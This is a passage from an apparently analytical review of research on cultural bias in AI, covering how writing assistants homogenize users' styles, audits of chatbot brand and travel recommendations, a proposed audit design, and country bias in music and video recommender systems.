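All these studies treat people's preferences as something a model can match or fail to match. A model may also change those preferences, or at least what people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives.

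Each participant wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with GPT-4o, which offered to complete their sentences a few words at a time. The others wrote without its help.

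The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for a favourite food, and Christmas first for a festival. Indians accepted an average of 25% of suggestions per task, and Americans accepted 19%. Suggested text made up 53% of the Indians' writing and 42% of the Americans'.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar the texts were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 when both groups wrote without the model and 0.54 when both used it. To see which group's writing had changed more, they compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unassisted writing. The model made Indians' writing more similar to Americans' unassisted writing (an effect of 0.22 standard deviations) and had a smaller effect in the other direction (0.12).

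They also trained a simple classifier to tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% when people used the model, and from 82.9% to 60% for the emails alone. That 60% is only slightly better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time because 36 of the 65 assisted emails came from Indians. The emails mention no festivals or dishes, which suggests that the model changed how people wrote as well as what they mentioned.

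Some changes are easy to see in the texts. Without the model, one Indian described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali. A text on the same festival written with the model's help described family gatherings, gifts and warmth. Assisted descriptions of biryani used phrases like "rich flavors" and left out regional recipes and side dishes.

The evidence that people wrote more alike is stronger than the evidence that Indians wrote more like Americans. Similarity also rose within each group, so both were partly converging on the model's own style. Indians also used more of the model's text, which could by itself explain why their writing changed more. Agarwal and colleagues accept this but argue that heavier reliance is part of how the harm occurs.

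Their statistical tests also overstate how certain the results are, because they treat almost 7,000 pairs of texts as independent observations. The pairs come from only 118 people, and each text appears in dozens of pairs.

The evidence that the model changed people's choices is weak. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, and none without suggestions did. The share who chose Christmas hardly changed, at 3 of 24 people without suggestions and 5 of 36 with them. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%, a difference of a few people.

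### Drafts that clash with the writer's culture

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that tested influence in both directions. In it, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For each of the other two, they received a finished draft that they could use, edit or ignore. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

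The researchers counted expressions such as apologies and softened requests per 100 words. Without a draft, Japanese participants used more of them than Americans did. Participants who were given a draft shifted toward its style, and the shift was larger when that style clashed with their culture. Americans became more indirect with the indirect draft, and Japanese participants became more direct with the direct one. A model that writes in a Japanese style can therefore change how Americans write too.

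The larger effect of a clashing draft doesn't necessarily mean that people resist it less. Suppose someone's own emails score 8 for indirectness, and the two drafts score 10 and 2. If the person ends up halfway between their own style and each draft, the first moves them by 1 point and the second by 3, because the second starts further from their style.

The size of the shifts is also a poor guide to everyday use, because Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts that contrasted most in style. They found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote less direct drafts when prompted in Japanese than in English. A Japanese employee who asks for help in Japanese would therefore often get a draft closer to local manners than the direct one in the experiment.

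### Opinions and lasting change

Writing with a model can also affect what people think. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which people who wrote with a deliberately slanted model shifted their views toward the model's slant. The experiment shows that such influence is possible, but because the slant was deliberate, it doesn't measure how much an ordinary assistant's default values affect its users.

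None of the writing experiments can show whether the influence lasts. Agarwal's participants spent about three minutes on each assisted text, for a payment of two dollars, and nobody read the leave request. Many may have accepted a phrase to finish sooner. Sakai's participants had jobs in which they might send such emails, but they too were writing to imaginary supervisors. Neither study asked people to write without help afterwards, so the changes may have ended with the task. Over months of use, people might learn to ignore unsuitable suggestions, or they might adopt the model's style as their own. To find out, researchers would need to have one group write with a model for months and another write without one, then compare how both groups write unaided.

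Some researchers look for lasting change in public writing by measuring whether posts on a website have become more alike since ChatGPT appeared. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that this method can end up mostly measuring how long the posts are. An earlier study by Liu had found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' changed much less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of that difference remained.

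Agarwal's experiment is less prone to this error because its four groups wrote texts of similar length at about the same time. But over several years, the length of online posts almost always changes. After Liu and Shu corrected for length, the difference between conservatives and liberals disappeared. The two camps had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022, but this stopped before ChatGPT's release.

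## Audits of the recommendations chatbots give

When someone asks a chatbot which laptop to buy or where to spend a weekend, the answer determines which products and places they hear about. Researchers audit these answers by sending a model many such requests and counting what it recommends. The method resembles asking the open questions that models so often answered with Japan, but here the requests are for things to buy, watch or visit.

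One of the most detailed audits is ChoiceEval, which researchers from the company Stupid Human and the University of Oxford published in March 2026 in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*.

### How ChoiceEval works

The researchers wanted questions like the ones real users ask, so they started with nine user types adapted from market research. Seven of them each have a different main concern: quality, price, new technology, health, ethics, convenience or experiences. The other two cover people with different levels of expertise and people with regional or cultural preferences. GPT-4o adapted each type to ten topics and wrote 23 questions for every combination, which makes 207 questions per topic and 2,070 in total. The researchers then checked the questions by hand.

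The researchers put each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in a new chat with no history. The user types shaped the questions, but they gave the models no persona, so the answers mainly reflect the models' default preferences.

GPT-4o then read each answer five times and listed the answer's top five recommendations each time. The five items listed most often became the final list. A reviewer merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France", and agreed with the final lists for all 15 questions checked per topic.

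One measure is the inclusion rate, the share of answers on a topic whose top five include the model's favourite item. The other compares regions. The researchers assigned each company, university or city to the United States, Europe, Asia or elsewhere, and counted how many of the top-five slots each region filled. If one region fills a slots and another fills b, the smoothed log ratio is

ln((a + 0.5) / (b + 0.5)).

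Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the ratio defined when a region has no slots. Suppose American companies fill 40 slots for one user type and European companies fill 10. The log ratio is ln(40.5/10.5) = 1.35, which corresponds to an adjusted ratio of about 3.9 to 1. Zero means equal shares, and a negative value means the second region has more slots. The researchers averaged the log ratios of the nine user types and tested whether the average differed from zero.

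### What the three models recommended

Averaged over the ten topics, the item each model recommended most often appeared in 71% of Gemini's answers, 76% of GPT-4o's and 70% of DeepSeek's. Samsung appeared in every DeepSeek answer about smartphones, and Tesla appeared in about nine in ten of each model's answers about electric cars. Preferences for places were mostly weaker. Portland, the weekend city GPT-4o recommended most often, appeared in 28% of its answers.

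A high inclusion rate does not necessarily indicate bias. For example, a list of five smartphone makers would be odd without Samsung. The regional comparison is more informative. Each cell of the table gives the log ratio of American to European items, followed by the log ratio of American to Asian items.

| Topic | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 0.89 / 1.47 | 1.12 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.75 |
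| Hotel chains | 1.63 / 2.54 | 1.17 / 2.41 | 1.20 / 1.86 |
| Laptops | 4.38 / 0.08 | 4.96 / 0.75 | 4.02 / 0.54 |
| Running shoes | 1.56 / 1.91 | 1.48 / 1.98 | 1.11 / 2.21 |
| Smartphones | 2.46 / −0.03 | 2.89 / −0.36 | 1.41 / −0.03 |
| Telecommunication services | 3.05 / 3.57 | 1.33 / 4.94 | 1.57 / 3.12 |
| Universities | 2.46 / 3.74 | 2.15 / 4.96 | 2.58 / 4.94 |
| Weekend getaway cities | 3.86 / 3.86 | 1.71 / 2.73 | −1.00 / 0.31 |

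The chatbots recommended American items more often than others in most comparisons, with some exceptions. GPT-4o recommended Asian smartphone makers somewhat more often than American ones, and Gemini and DeepSeek recommended the two about equally. Gemini also recommended American and Asian laptop makers about equally. DeepSeek recommended about 2.7 European cities for a weekend trip for every American one, and it recommended Paris most often. The researchers analysed wine by country. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended French wine most often, while GPT-4o recommended American wine most often.

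The researchers conclude that DeepSeek is more balanced than the two American models. The averages support this, but the topic of weekend cities accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the average American lead over Asia is 1.91 for DeepSeek and 1.90 for Gemini. DeepSeek also favoured American universities over European ones more strongly than either American model did. The results are therefore weak evidence that a developer's nationality determines what its model recommends.

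The researchers also write that the American lead in Gemini and GPT-4o approached or exceeded 7 to 1 in all their comparisons, but their own figures include smaller leads. GPT-4o, for example, recommended American makers of electric cars only about 2.4 times as often as Asian ones.

### The trouble with expecting equal shares

The statistical test compares the number of slots each region gets with an equal split, which there is no reason to expect. Few large laptop makers are European, so a model that recommended as many European laptops as American ones would give strange advice. A significant result shows that the shares are unequal, but not that they differ from market shares or from what users want.

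The largest ratios also depend on the smoothing, in which the researchers added 0.5 to each count. GPT-4o's log ratio of 4.96 for laptops would mean that American laptops appear 143 times as often as European ones, but 71 American slots and no European ones would give about the same value, since ln(71.5/0.5) = 4.96. If the researchers had added 0.1, those counts would have given a ratio of 711.

Another step may exaggerate the American lead. Before comparing regions, the researchers dropped every item that appeared in fewer than 5% of a topic's answers, which means ten or fewer of the 207. If a model recommended ten Asian universities in ten answers each, all 100 recommendations would be dropped, and the model would seem never to recommend an Asian university. When a model repeats a few American names but varies its foreign ones, this rule makes its recommendations look more American than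 they are.

GPT-4o both wrote and answered the questions, and it may have written them as if the user were American. The pattern holds across all nine user types, but these are different styles of question, not independent samples of users.

The researchers asked all their questions in English, from Sweden, in March 2025, and newer models have since replaced the three they tested. Swedes would more often ask in Swedish, so the audit comes closer to measuring what an English speaker who gave no location received in early 2025 than what Swedes received.

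### Comparisons with market data

The researchers compared some of their results with outside data to see whether American companies and universities simply lead their fields. The comparison for universities is the most convincing. The top ten in the 2025 QS World University Rankings has five European universities, four American and one Asian, but each model's ten most recommended universities were mostly American.

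For running shoes, they counted four American, three European and three Asian companies in a global top ten, whereas the models mostly recommended American brands. But the source they cite ranks footwear companies by revenue, which includes much more than running shoes, and counting companies gives the largest the same weight as the tenth. For electric cars, they point out that the Chinese company BYD sells the most worldwide, although Tesla was every model's top recommendation. Worldwide sales are weak evidence of which cars a buyer in Sweden or Brazil can get. For hotels, they name two Asian chains but give no figures.

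The comparison for weekend cities is the least convincing. Gemini's ten most frequent recommendations were all American, as were nine of GPT-4o's, while eight of the ten cities that international travellers visit most are in Asia and the other two are in Europe. But people usually spend a weekend fairly close to home, so a list of Asian cities is of little use to an American. Gemini's most frequent recommendation was Asheville, North Carolina, which is too far for a Swede's weekend trip. A default to American users explains the result better than an error about which cities are popular.

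These checks make it unlikely that American dominance explains the results for universities, and they raise doubts about shoes and cars. They don't show whether the recommendations suit users, because none of them records what people in a particular country choose.

The choice of benchmark can also reverse an audit's conclusion. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on five categories of products and services. They asked each model for recommendations in each category 40 times. They compiled a list of competing brands, mostly from market data, to see which ones the models left out. The models never named some large brands, such as Philips for coffee makers and L.L.Bean for hiking jackets.

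In most categories, a brand's prominence in the recommendations was only weakly related to its salience, a marketing measure of how readily people think of it. But prominence rose with the number of Google searches for the brand, with a correlation of 0.63. Auditors might therefore conclude that models tend to recommend popular brands if they measure popularity by searches, but not if they measure it by salience.

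### Asking in the local language

Newer audits suggest that ChoiceEval's results would have been different in other languages. In August 2026, Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, asked ChatGPT to recommend accounting software for freelancers. He made each request six times while logged out, using internet connections in four cities. The table shows how many of the six answers named the local product recommended most often and how many named any global product.

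| Connection | Language | Most frequent local product | Any global product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | German | 6 | 0 |
| Berlin | English | 3 | 6 |
| Oslo | Norwegian | 6 | 0 |
| Oslo | English | 1 | 6 |
| Istanbul | Turkish | 6 | 0 |
| Istanbul | English | 0 | 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | 6 | 1 |
| Tallinn | Russian | 4 | 6 |
| Tallinn | English | 0 | 6 |

The location a request was sent from also affected the recommendations. A request in Turkish from Berlin mostly produced German products, described in Turkish. This could suit a Turkish-speaking freelancer in Germany, who has to follow German tax rules. When requests were sent in English from Tallinn, two of the six answers mentioned that the user was in Estonia and that local tax rules favoured local software, but recommended only foreign products.

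The pattern did not hold for project management software. ChatGPT named no domestic product in any language, even though Germany has several. Żatuchin suggests that language matters more for products tied to national regulations, but the study used only one request for each kind of software, so it can't test this explanation.

Six repetitions are also too few to show that a recommendation is stable. A product that comes first 90% of the time has a 53% chance of coming first in all six runs (0.9⁶). The top recommendation changed between identical runs for four of the six software requests in the broader set.

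*The Language Blind Spot* (Żatuchin, 2026), a larger study with similar results, collected 35,640 answers about 66 brands in 12 European languages from versions of GPT, Gemini and Perplexity that could search the web. Some questions were about the leading companies in an industry in a named country. Switching from English to a brand's home language raised the share of answers that named the brand by 80 percentage points for local brands, but by only 15 for international ones. Part of this gap may come from how mentions were counted. Lithuania's postal company, for instance, is called Lietuvos paštas at home but Lithuanian Post in English, so a search for one name would miss the other.

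Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how visible brands are in AI answers, so he has a commercial interest in both results. The differences in the accounting test are still too large to be due to chance. Neither study shows whether the differences come from the model or from the web pages it retrieves. Web search may not always make answers more local. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models use less local and less diverse news in the region than search engines do.

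### Telling the model where the user comes from

Other audits name the user's nationality and record how the recommendations change. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (Andre, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose 20 films for a user from a list of 500 highly rated ones. "Cold start" means the system has no record of what the user likes. The researchers counted films from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand as Western.

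| User in the prompt | Western share of recommended films |
|---|---|
| No description | 91.3% |
| "an American" | 94.0% |
| "a German" | 91.3% |
| "a Muslim" | 85.3% |
| "a Chinese" | 48.0% |
| "a Japanese" | 22.0% |
| "an African" | 96.0% |

Andre and colleagues interpret the first figure as a Western bias, but they don't report how many of the 500 films were Western. Choosing at random would give nearly the same result if 90% were Western, while the same figure would show a strong preference if only 60% were. The makeup of the list might also explain the surprising result for "an African", since the model would have had little to choose from if hardly any of the films were African.

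The differences between users are better evidence, because the list was the same for all of them. The model clearly responds to some nationalities. But a Japanese user who gets about 16 non-Western films out of 20 may not be better served than one who gets the default list. That depends on what Japanese viewers like to watch, which the study didn't measure.

The study's main score compares the films recommended for each stated identity with those recommended for a user with no description, and counts any difference as bias. A model that gave everyone the same Western films would therefore get a perfect score, even though, as Andre and colleagues acknowledge, it might be failing to personalise.

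In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to suggest master's programmes for 360 invented students. The students spanned 40 nationalities, three genders and three levels of wealth. Depending on the model, 52% to 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom, even though every prompt stated the student's nationality.

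Asking for universities "regionally accessible from my location" had mixed effects. Gemma's recommendations covered 37 countries instead of 22, and Mistral's covered 43 instead of 27, while Llama's covered about 60 either way. Nigeria's representation score rose in all three models, but South Africa's fell to zero in all three. India and Brazil scored zero with and without the request.

A country can score zero even when a chatbot recommends one of its universities. Shailya and colleagues multiply a country's representation by a measure of how highly its recommended universities rank within the country. Llama named one of the 46 Indian universities in the QS rankings, but that university scored zero on the within-country measure, so India's total was zero.

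Like ChoiceEval, the study uses rankings as a benchmark instead of students' choices. It also uses the distance between two capital cities to estimate how accessible a university is, which ignores scholarships and visa rules. Many applicants want to study in the United States or Britain, so the 52–80% share for those countries could partly match demand, but the study can't show how much of it does.

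### When only the wording hints at a background

People who don't state their nationality may still reveal something about it by how they write. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for restaurant recommendations in Southern American English, Indian English and a mixture of Hindi and English. Each prompt listed 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants, and the model had to choose 20. Because the list was balanced, its makeup can't explain a preference for either kind, whereas the makeup of the catalogue might explain a preference in the film study.

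Llama-3.1-70B chose an average of 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the request mixed Hindi and English than when it was in American English, and 3.78 more when it was in Indian English. The smaller Llama model also chose 2 to 3 more. But gpt-oss-20b chose fewer Indian restaurants for the mixed requests than for those in American English, and gpt-oss-120b showed no significant difference.

The wording of the requests may explain part of the effect in Llama. One of the Southern requests was for "down-home restaurants", which in effect means American cooking, while its Indian English counterpart was only for good ones. The result for gpt-oss-120b is also uncertain, because the researchers kept only answers with exactly 20 restaurants. Judging by their test statistics, this removed about three quarters of the gpt-oss answers, compared with less than a tenth of Llama's.

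Venkateswaran and colleagues recommend that developers make recommendations independent of dialect, so that models don't stereotype users. A model built this way wouldn't assume that someone who writes Indian English wants Indian food. But if speakers of Indian English do choose Indian restaurants more often, ignoring their dialect would make recommendations suit them less well on average. To weigh these concerns, researchers would need to know what these users choose and how much their choices vary.

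### The missing comparison with users

Published audits that compare a chatbot's recommendations with the choices of people in the same country are hard to find. The closest is *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026), which collected restaurant recommendations from five models for 304 neighbourhoods in the United States. Even when choosing from a fixed list of real restaurants, the models never recommended 41.5% of them. In a simulation where many people followed the advice, visits shifted from chains and fast food to independent and full-service restaurants.

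This suggests that the models' recommendations differ from people's current habits, but not that the recommendations are bad. Some diners might be glad to hear about an independent restaurant. The study also covers only one country.

*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025) started from people's own choices, using the listening histories of 64 employees of the music service Deezer. But the employees rated model-written descriptions of their taste, not recommended songs. Companies have far more records of people's choices in their platform logs.

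The gap matters more as agents begin to buy things for users. A chatbot's user can reject a suggestion before buying, but the ChoiceEval researchers point out that when an agent does the buying, the model's preferences can determine which companies are considered at all.

Agents may have different biases from chatbots, because they often choose from a page of products instead of naming brands from memory. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), shopping agents favoured products in the top row, and telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to ignore position reduced this preference without removing it. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that models strongly preferred well-known brands when products were otherwise identical, but the brands' dominance disappeared when the products differed at all in quality. An audit of brand names alone may therefore overstate how much an agent with detailed product information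 would favour famous brands.

### A design for a better audit

In a better audit, researchers would recruit a representative sample in each country covered and ask participants to write requests in their own words and language. The requests should go beyond shopping and travel to subjects where values matter more, such as whom to turn to after a death in the family. None of ChoiceEval's ten topics would show whether a model tends to suggest a priest or a counsellor in that situation.

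The same people would then choose from a list of options available where they live. Local researchers should draw up the list before anyone queries a model, so that it includes options the models never mention. The participants' choices would replace equal shares as the benchmark. Suppose Swedish participants choose 30 American and 20 European products, and a model recommends 40 and 10. The model's log ratio is 1.35, as in the earlier example, and the participants' is ln(30.5/20.5) = 0.40. The difference of 0.95 means that the model's ratio of American to European products is 2.6 times the participants' ratio. If the participants had also chosen 40 and 10, the difference would be zero, but ChoiceEval's method would still show a strong American bias.

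The audit should also record how often each participant's own choice appears among the model's top five, because a model could match the national mix by recommending the right proportion of American products to the wrong people. Since people can't choose what they have never heard of, participants should then compare the model's suggestions with their original choice without knowing which is which. This would let the audit credit a model for introducing people to something they like better.

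Researchers would send each request in four versions, all through a connection in the participant's country. The versions resemble the four conditions in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), which tested how language and stated country affect the advice models give.

| Language of the request | Country stated | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Local | No | The default that most local users get |
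| Local | Yes | What the model recommends with both clues |
| English | No | The default for people who write in English |
| English | Yes | Whether naming the country makes up for using English |

That study used the English version with no stated country only for the United States, which made it hard to separate the effect of language from differences between countries. A better audit would use all four versions in every country. It would also send some requests through a foreign connection, since ChatGPT's software recommendations depended on location as well as language.

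If the match is poor by default but good when the country is stated, the model can produce suitable recommendations but doesn't do so unprompted. The developer could have it ask where the user lives. If both matches are poor, the model may lack the knowledge, or may have it and not use it. Malthouse and colleagues' study suggests a way to tell which. The models they tested almost never recommended L.L.Bean jackets when the request realistically described a hiker's needs, but did so 88.5% of the time when it used language from the company's own marketing. Researchers could describe an overlooked local product in its maker's marketing language and see whether the model names it.

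Researchers should run each request several times, each time in a new session, and record the model version, the date and whether web search was on. With 30 runs, the margin of error for how often an item appears is at most about 18 percentage points, compared with about 40 for six runs. More runs can't make up for a narrow set of questions, so once the answers to each request are reasonably stable, researchers should spend the rest of their budget on more participants and more requests.

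## Detecting cultural mismatch in deployed recommender systems

Streaming services, video sites and online shops record what people in each country choose, which is evidence that audits of chatbots lack. They also record what they showed those people, and comparing the two can reveal which populations a service neglects. But past recommendations affect what people choose, and a mismatch may have nothing to do with language models.

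### Where language models enter a recommender

A large recommender usually works in stages. Retrieval picks a limited set of candidates from the catalogue, and ranking puts them in order. Other components describe the items and the users. Platforms have recently reported using language models for all of these tasks.

The Chinese shopping app Taobao uses language models to recommend products. According to *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), one model reads a shopper's history and writes a profile of their interests, a second predicts tags for products they may want, and a third explains the final recommendations. The tags help select which products to consider, so a cultural error in the profile or tags could change what shoppers see. If a shopper buys marigolds and clay lamps in October, a model that knows little about Diwali might infer an interest in gardening and lead the system to look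 for flowerpots. The profile model could also have picked up associations from DeepSeek-R1, because Taobao's team trained it partly on 19,000 examples that DeepSeek-R1 had generated and people had selected.

A skew could also enter through embeddings. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) describes GLIDE, which turns each podcast episode's title and description into an embedding and compresses that into a code of four tokens. A small Llama model reads a listener's recent history, along with details such as their country, and generates codes for episodes they may like. When several episodes share a code, the system picks the most popular one available where the listener lives. D'Amico and colleagues find that episodes typically share a code when their descriptions are short or repetitive. An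 encoder that had learned little Welsh might also fail to tell Welsh podcasts apart, and the popularity rule would then hide all but the most popular. When Spotify employees rated the recommendations, they found some episodes in the wrong language or for the wrong locale.

YouTube retrieves videos in a similar way, using a model from Google's Gemini family (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025, *PLUM*). *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that Netflix has tested for ranking. The model receives a member's viewing history, country and other details as text, then scores every title in the catalogue. A news site that used a language model to tag or rank articles would face the same risks.

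Li, Houthooft and colleagues warn that language models used without further training recommend globally popular titles too often. But *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such models often favour popular items less than traditional recommenders do. Both could be true if "popular" means something different in each. A language model hasn't seen a platform's viewing figures, so it may overlook a local hit while recommending a film that people discuss all over the web. The platform's own data would then show weak popularity bias, even though the recommendations would still disadvantage small countries.

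*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that leaving the user's country out of the prompt might not help, because a model may still respond to names, locales or writing styles.

Developers also use language models to stand in for users when testing a system. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model summarise 90 days of a person's listening, then judge recommended podcasts against that summary. This kind of judge can catch errors that other tests miss. In one round of GLIDE's development, the judge and human raters both rated one version higher, while another that relied more on popular episodes scored better on the standard accuracy measure. But a judge model with little knowledge of a country's podcasts could approve a poor list for listeners there, so a platform would need to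 check its ratings against those of local listeners.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between the mix of items that people choose and the mix that a system shows them. The usual measure follows a 2018 proposal by Harald Steck, which *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) restates for films. For each user, p(g) is genre g's share of the films they have played, and q(g) is its share of the films the system recommends. The mismatch is the KL divergence, the sum over all genres of p(g) × ln(p(g)/q(g)), measured in nats. To study culture, researchers can replace genres with countries of origin.

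*Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of the field, gives Steck's reasons for choosing this measure: it is zero when the mixes are equal, responds to small differences, and favours less extreme mixes. It also penalises a cut to a rare category more heavily than an equal cut to a common one. Cutting a category from 10% to 5% gives a divergence of 0.021, while cutting one from 50% to 45% gives only 0.005. This is useful for minority cultures, since five percentage points may be half of what a small group wants.

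Suppose listeners in country A choose 40% local music but the service shows them 15%. The divergence is

0.4 ln(0.4/0.15) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.85) = 0.392 − 0.209 = 0.183 nats.

In country B, listeners choose 80% local music and the service shows them 85%. If A has 10% of the service's listening and B has 90%, the combined figures look excellent:

| Listeners | Local music chosen | Local music shown | Divergence (nats) |
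|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 15% | 0.183 |
| Country B | 80% | 85% | 0.009 |
| Both together | 76% | 78% | 0.001 |

Globally, the service appears to slightly favour local music, although listeners in A get less than half as much of it as they choose. B is much larger, and its small surplus more than cancels A's shortage. Averaging the two divergences instead of combining the mixes gives 0.026, which still hides most of the problem.

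The same thing can happen within a country. Suppose half the listeners play only local music, the other half play only foreign music, and the service shows everyone an even mix. The national divergence is zero, but each listener's own divergence is 0.69, so an auditor should calculate both. The divergence also doesn't show the direction of the mismatch, so the auditor needs to report the plain difference as well, which is −25 points for A and +5 for B.

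### What studies of music found

Researchers have studied country bias mostly in music recommenders. The main studies test conventional algorithms, which learn from users' listening histories and contain no language model.

*Traces of Globalization in Online Music Consumption Patterns* (Lesota, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses 14.6 million listening records from 2018 and 2019. They came from about 13,000 members of Last.fm, a site that logs what its members play on other services. American artists made 40% of the tracks and accounted for 45% of the listening.

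The researchers trained two algorithms on samples of this data and examined the top ten recommendations for each listener. ItemKNN recommends tracks similar to those a listener already plays, and treats two tracks as similar if the same people play both. NeuMF is a neural network that learns an embedding for every listener and track and predicts which tracks suit each listener. In all 19 countries studied outside the United States, NeuMF recommended more American and less domestic music than people had been playing. For German listeners, the American share rose from about 40% of plays to about 50% of recommendations. ItemKNN kept the average American share nearly unchanged. In Japan, Turkey, Italy and Finland, it recommended considerably more domestic music than people had played.

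A small skew could grow if an algorithm learns from choices it has influenced. Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* by simulating 100 rounds of recommendation for 11,776 Last.fm users. In each round, the algorithm recommended ten tracks to every user, the simulation added one of them to the user's history, and the algorithm trained again on the enlarged data. The simulation was about 2.5 times as likely to pick the first track on a list as the tenth.

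The table shows how the recommendations in the last round differed from what users originally played. The last column gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the shares of local, American and other music in each user's history before and after the simulation. Many survey studies use this measure.

| Algorithm | Local music recommended | American music recommended | Change in users' country mix |
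|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks | −47.5% | +15.6% | 0.13 |
| NeuMF | −39.7% | +17.0% | 0.10 |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | +7.5% | 0.09 |
| BPR | −6.6% | +3.5% | 0.08 |
| LightGCN | −3.5% | +0.5% | 0.08 |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% | +4.8% | 0.12 |

The percentages are relative. Local music made up 18% of listening at the start, so NeuMF's drop of 39.7% leaves about 11%.

ItemKNN had the best average for local music, but it changed users' country mix almost as much as recommending the most popular tracks did. In its average, increases in some countries offset decreases in others, as in the example of countries A and B. The local share of users' histories rose by 28.5% in Poland and fell by 15% in the United Kingdom. ItemKNN also best preserved the balance between popular and obscure tracks, so correcting for popularity won't necessarily correct for country.

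With recommenders other than NeuMF and the simple popularity rule, local music lost share in more countries than American music gained it, and tracks from third countries filled part of the gap. Some national figures also come from small samples. NeuMF cut the local share of Japanese users' histories by 66.5%, but the sample included only 101 Japanese users.

The simulated listeners never search for a song or hear one from a friend, which probably exaggerates the feedback. The average user started with about 194 recorded tracks, so the simulation increased their history by half using recommendations alone. Lesota and colleagues also caution that an artist's country is a weak indicator of culture, since a Finnish band may sing in English.

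### When the direction of the bias changes

In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2022 experiment with data from the streaming service Deezer. Their sample had 10,000 users each from France, Germany and Brazil. They measured bias as the share of local music in a user's recommendations minus its share in the user's listening, averaged over users.

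The results on the Last.fm data were similar to the original ones. In all three countries, with the same settings, both algorithms recommended more local music on Deezer than people played. Last.fm attracts enthusiasts with unusual tastes, which may explain part of the difference. Eight of the ten tracks its French users played most were by artists from outside France and Belgium, and most of those were British. Deezer's French users mostly played recent French rap and pop. In Brazil, the local share of listening was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm.

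Training a separate model for each country also reversed some biases, as did recommending 50 tracks instead of ten. The source of the country labels mattered too. In Germany, NeuMF was biased against local music when the labels gave the country where an artist was active, and towards it when they gave the artist's country of origin. Local music made up 50% of French users' labelled listening under the first kind of label and 34% under the second. No source covered all listening, and for Brazil 59–64% of it had no label.

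Given these results, a single figure from one dataset is weak evidence even about the direction of a bias. But the results don't rule out real country biases. On Deezer, for example, Brazil had the largest bias towards local music under nearly every setting.

There is much less evidence about language models inside recommenders. Spotify tested GLIDE on listeners for 21 days and found that they played 14.3% more from podcasts they had never tried, but the test covered only English-speaking markets. At YouTube, He and colleagues found that it took 2.6 times as many different videos to account for 95% of recommendations with their language model as with the older system, and 13 times as many for short videos. This wider range might help creators in small countries, but He and colleagues report it by video length, not by country.

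Other studies test language models outside any platform, as Andre and colleagues did with films. *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (2025) asked two models in four languages to name top artists and rate the music of different regions. These tests can't measure how much of a model's cultural leaning remains after a platform trains the model on millions of user choices.

### Commonality, a different aim

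Calibration treats people's past choices as the target. *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro et al., 2022) proposes a different aim, based on the principles of public service broadcasting. Its measure, commonality, reflects how far recommendations familiarise a whole population with specified categories of culture, such as films by directors from an under-represented group.

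A simplified example shows how the two aims conflict. Suppose one viewer already likes such films and another has never watched one. A calibrated system might give the first viewer a 90% chance of becoming familiar with them and the second a 10% chance. A system that showed both viewers the same list might give each a 50% chance. The average is 50% either way, but the chance that both become familiar with the films is 9% with the calibrated system (0.9 × 0.1) and 25% with the shared list (0.5 × 0.5). The shared list therefore scores higher on commonality, which depends on reaching every viewer.

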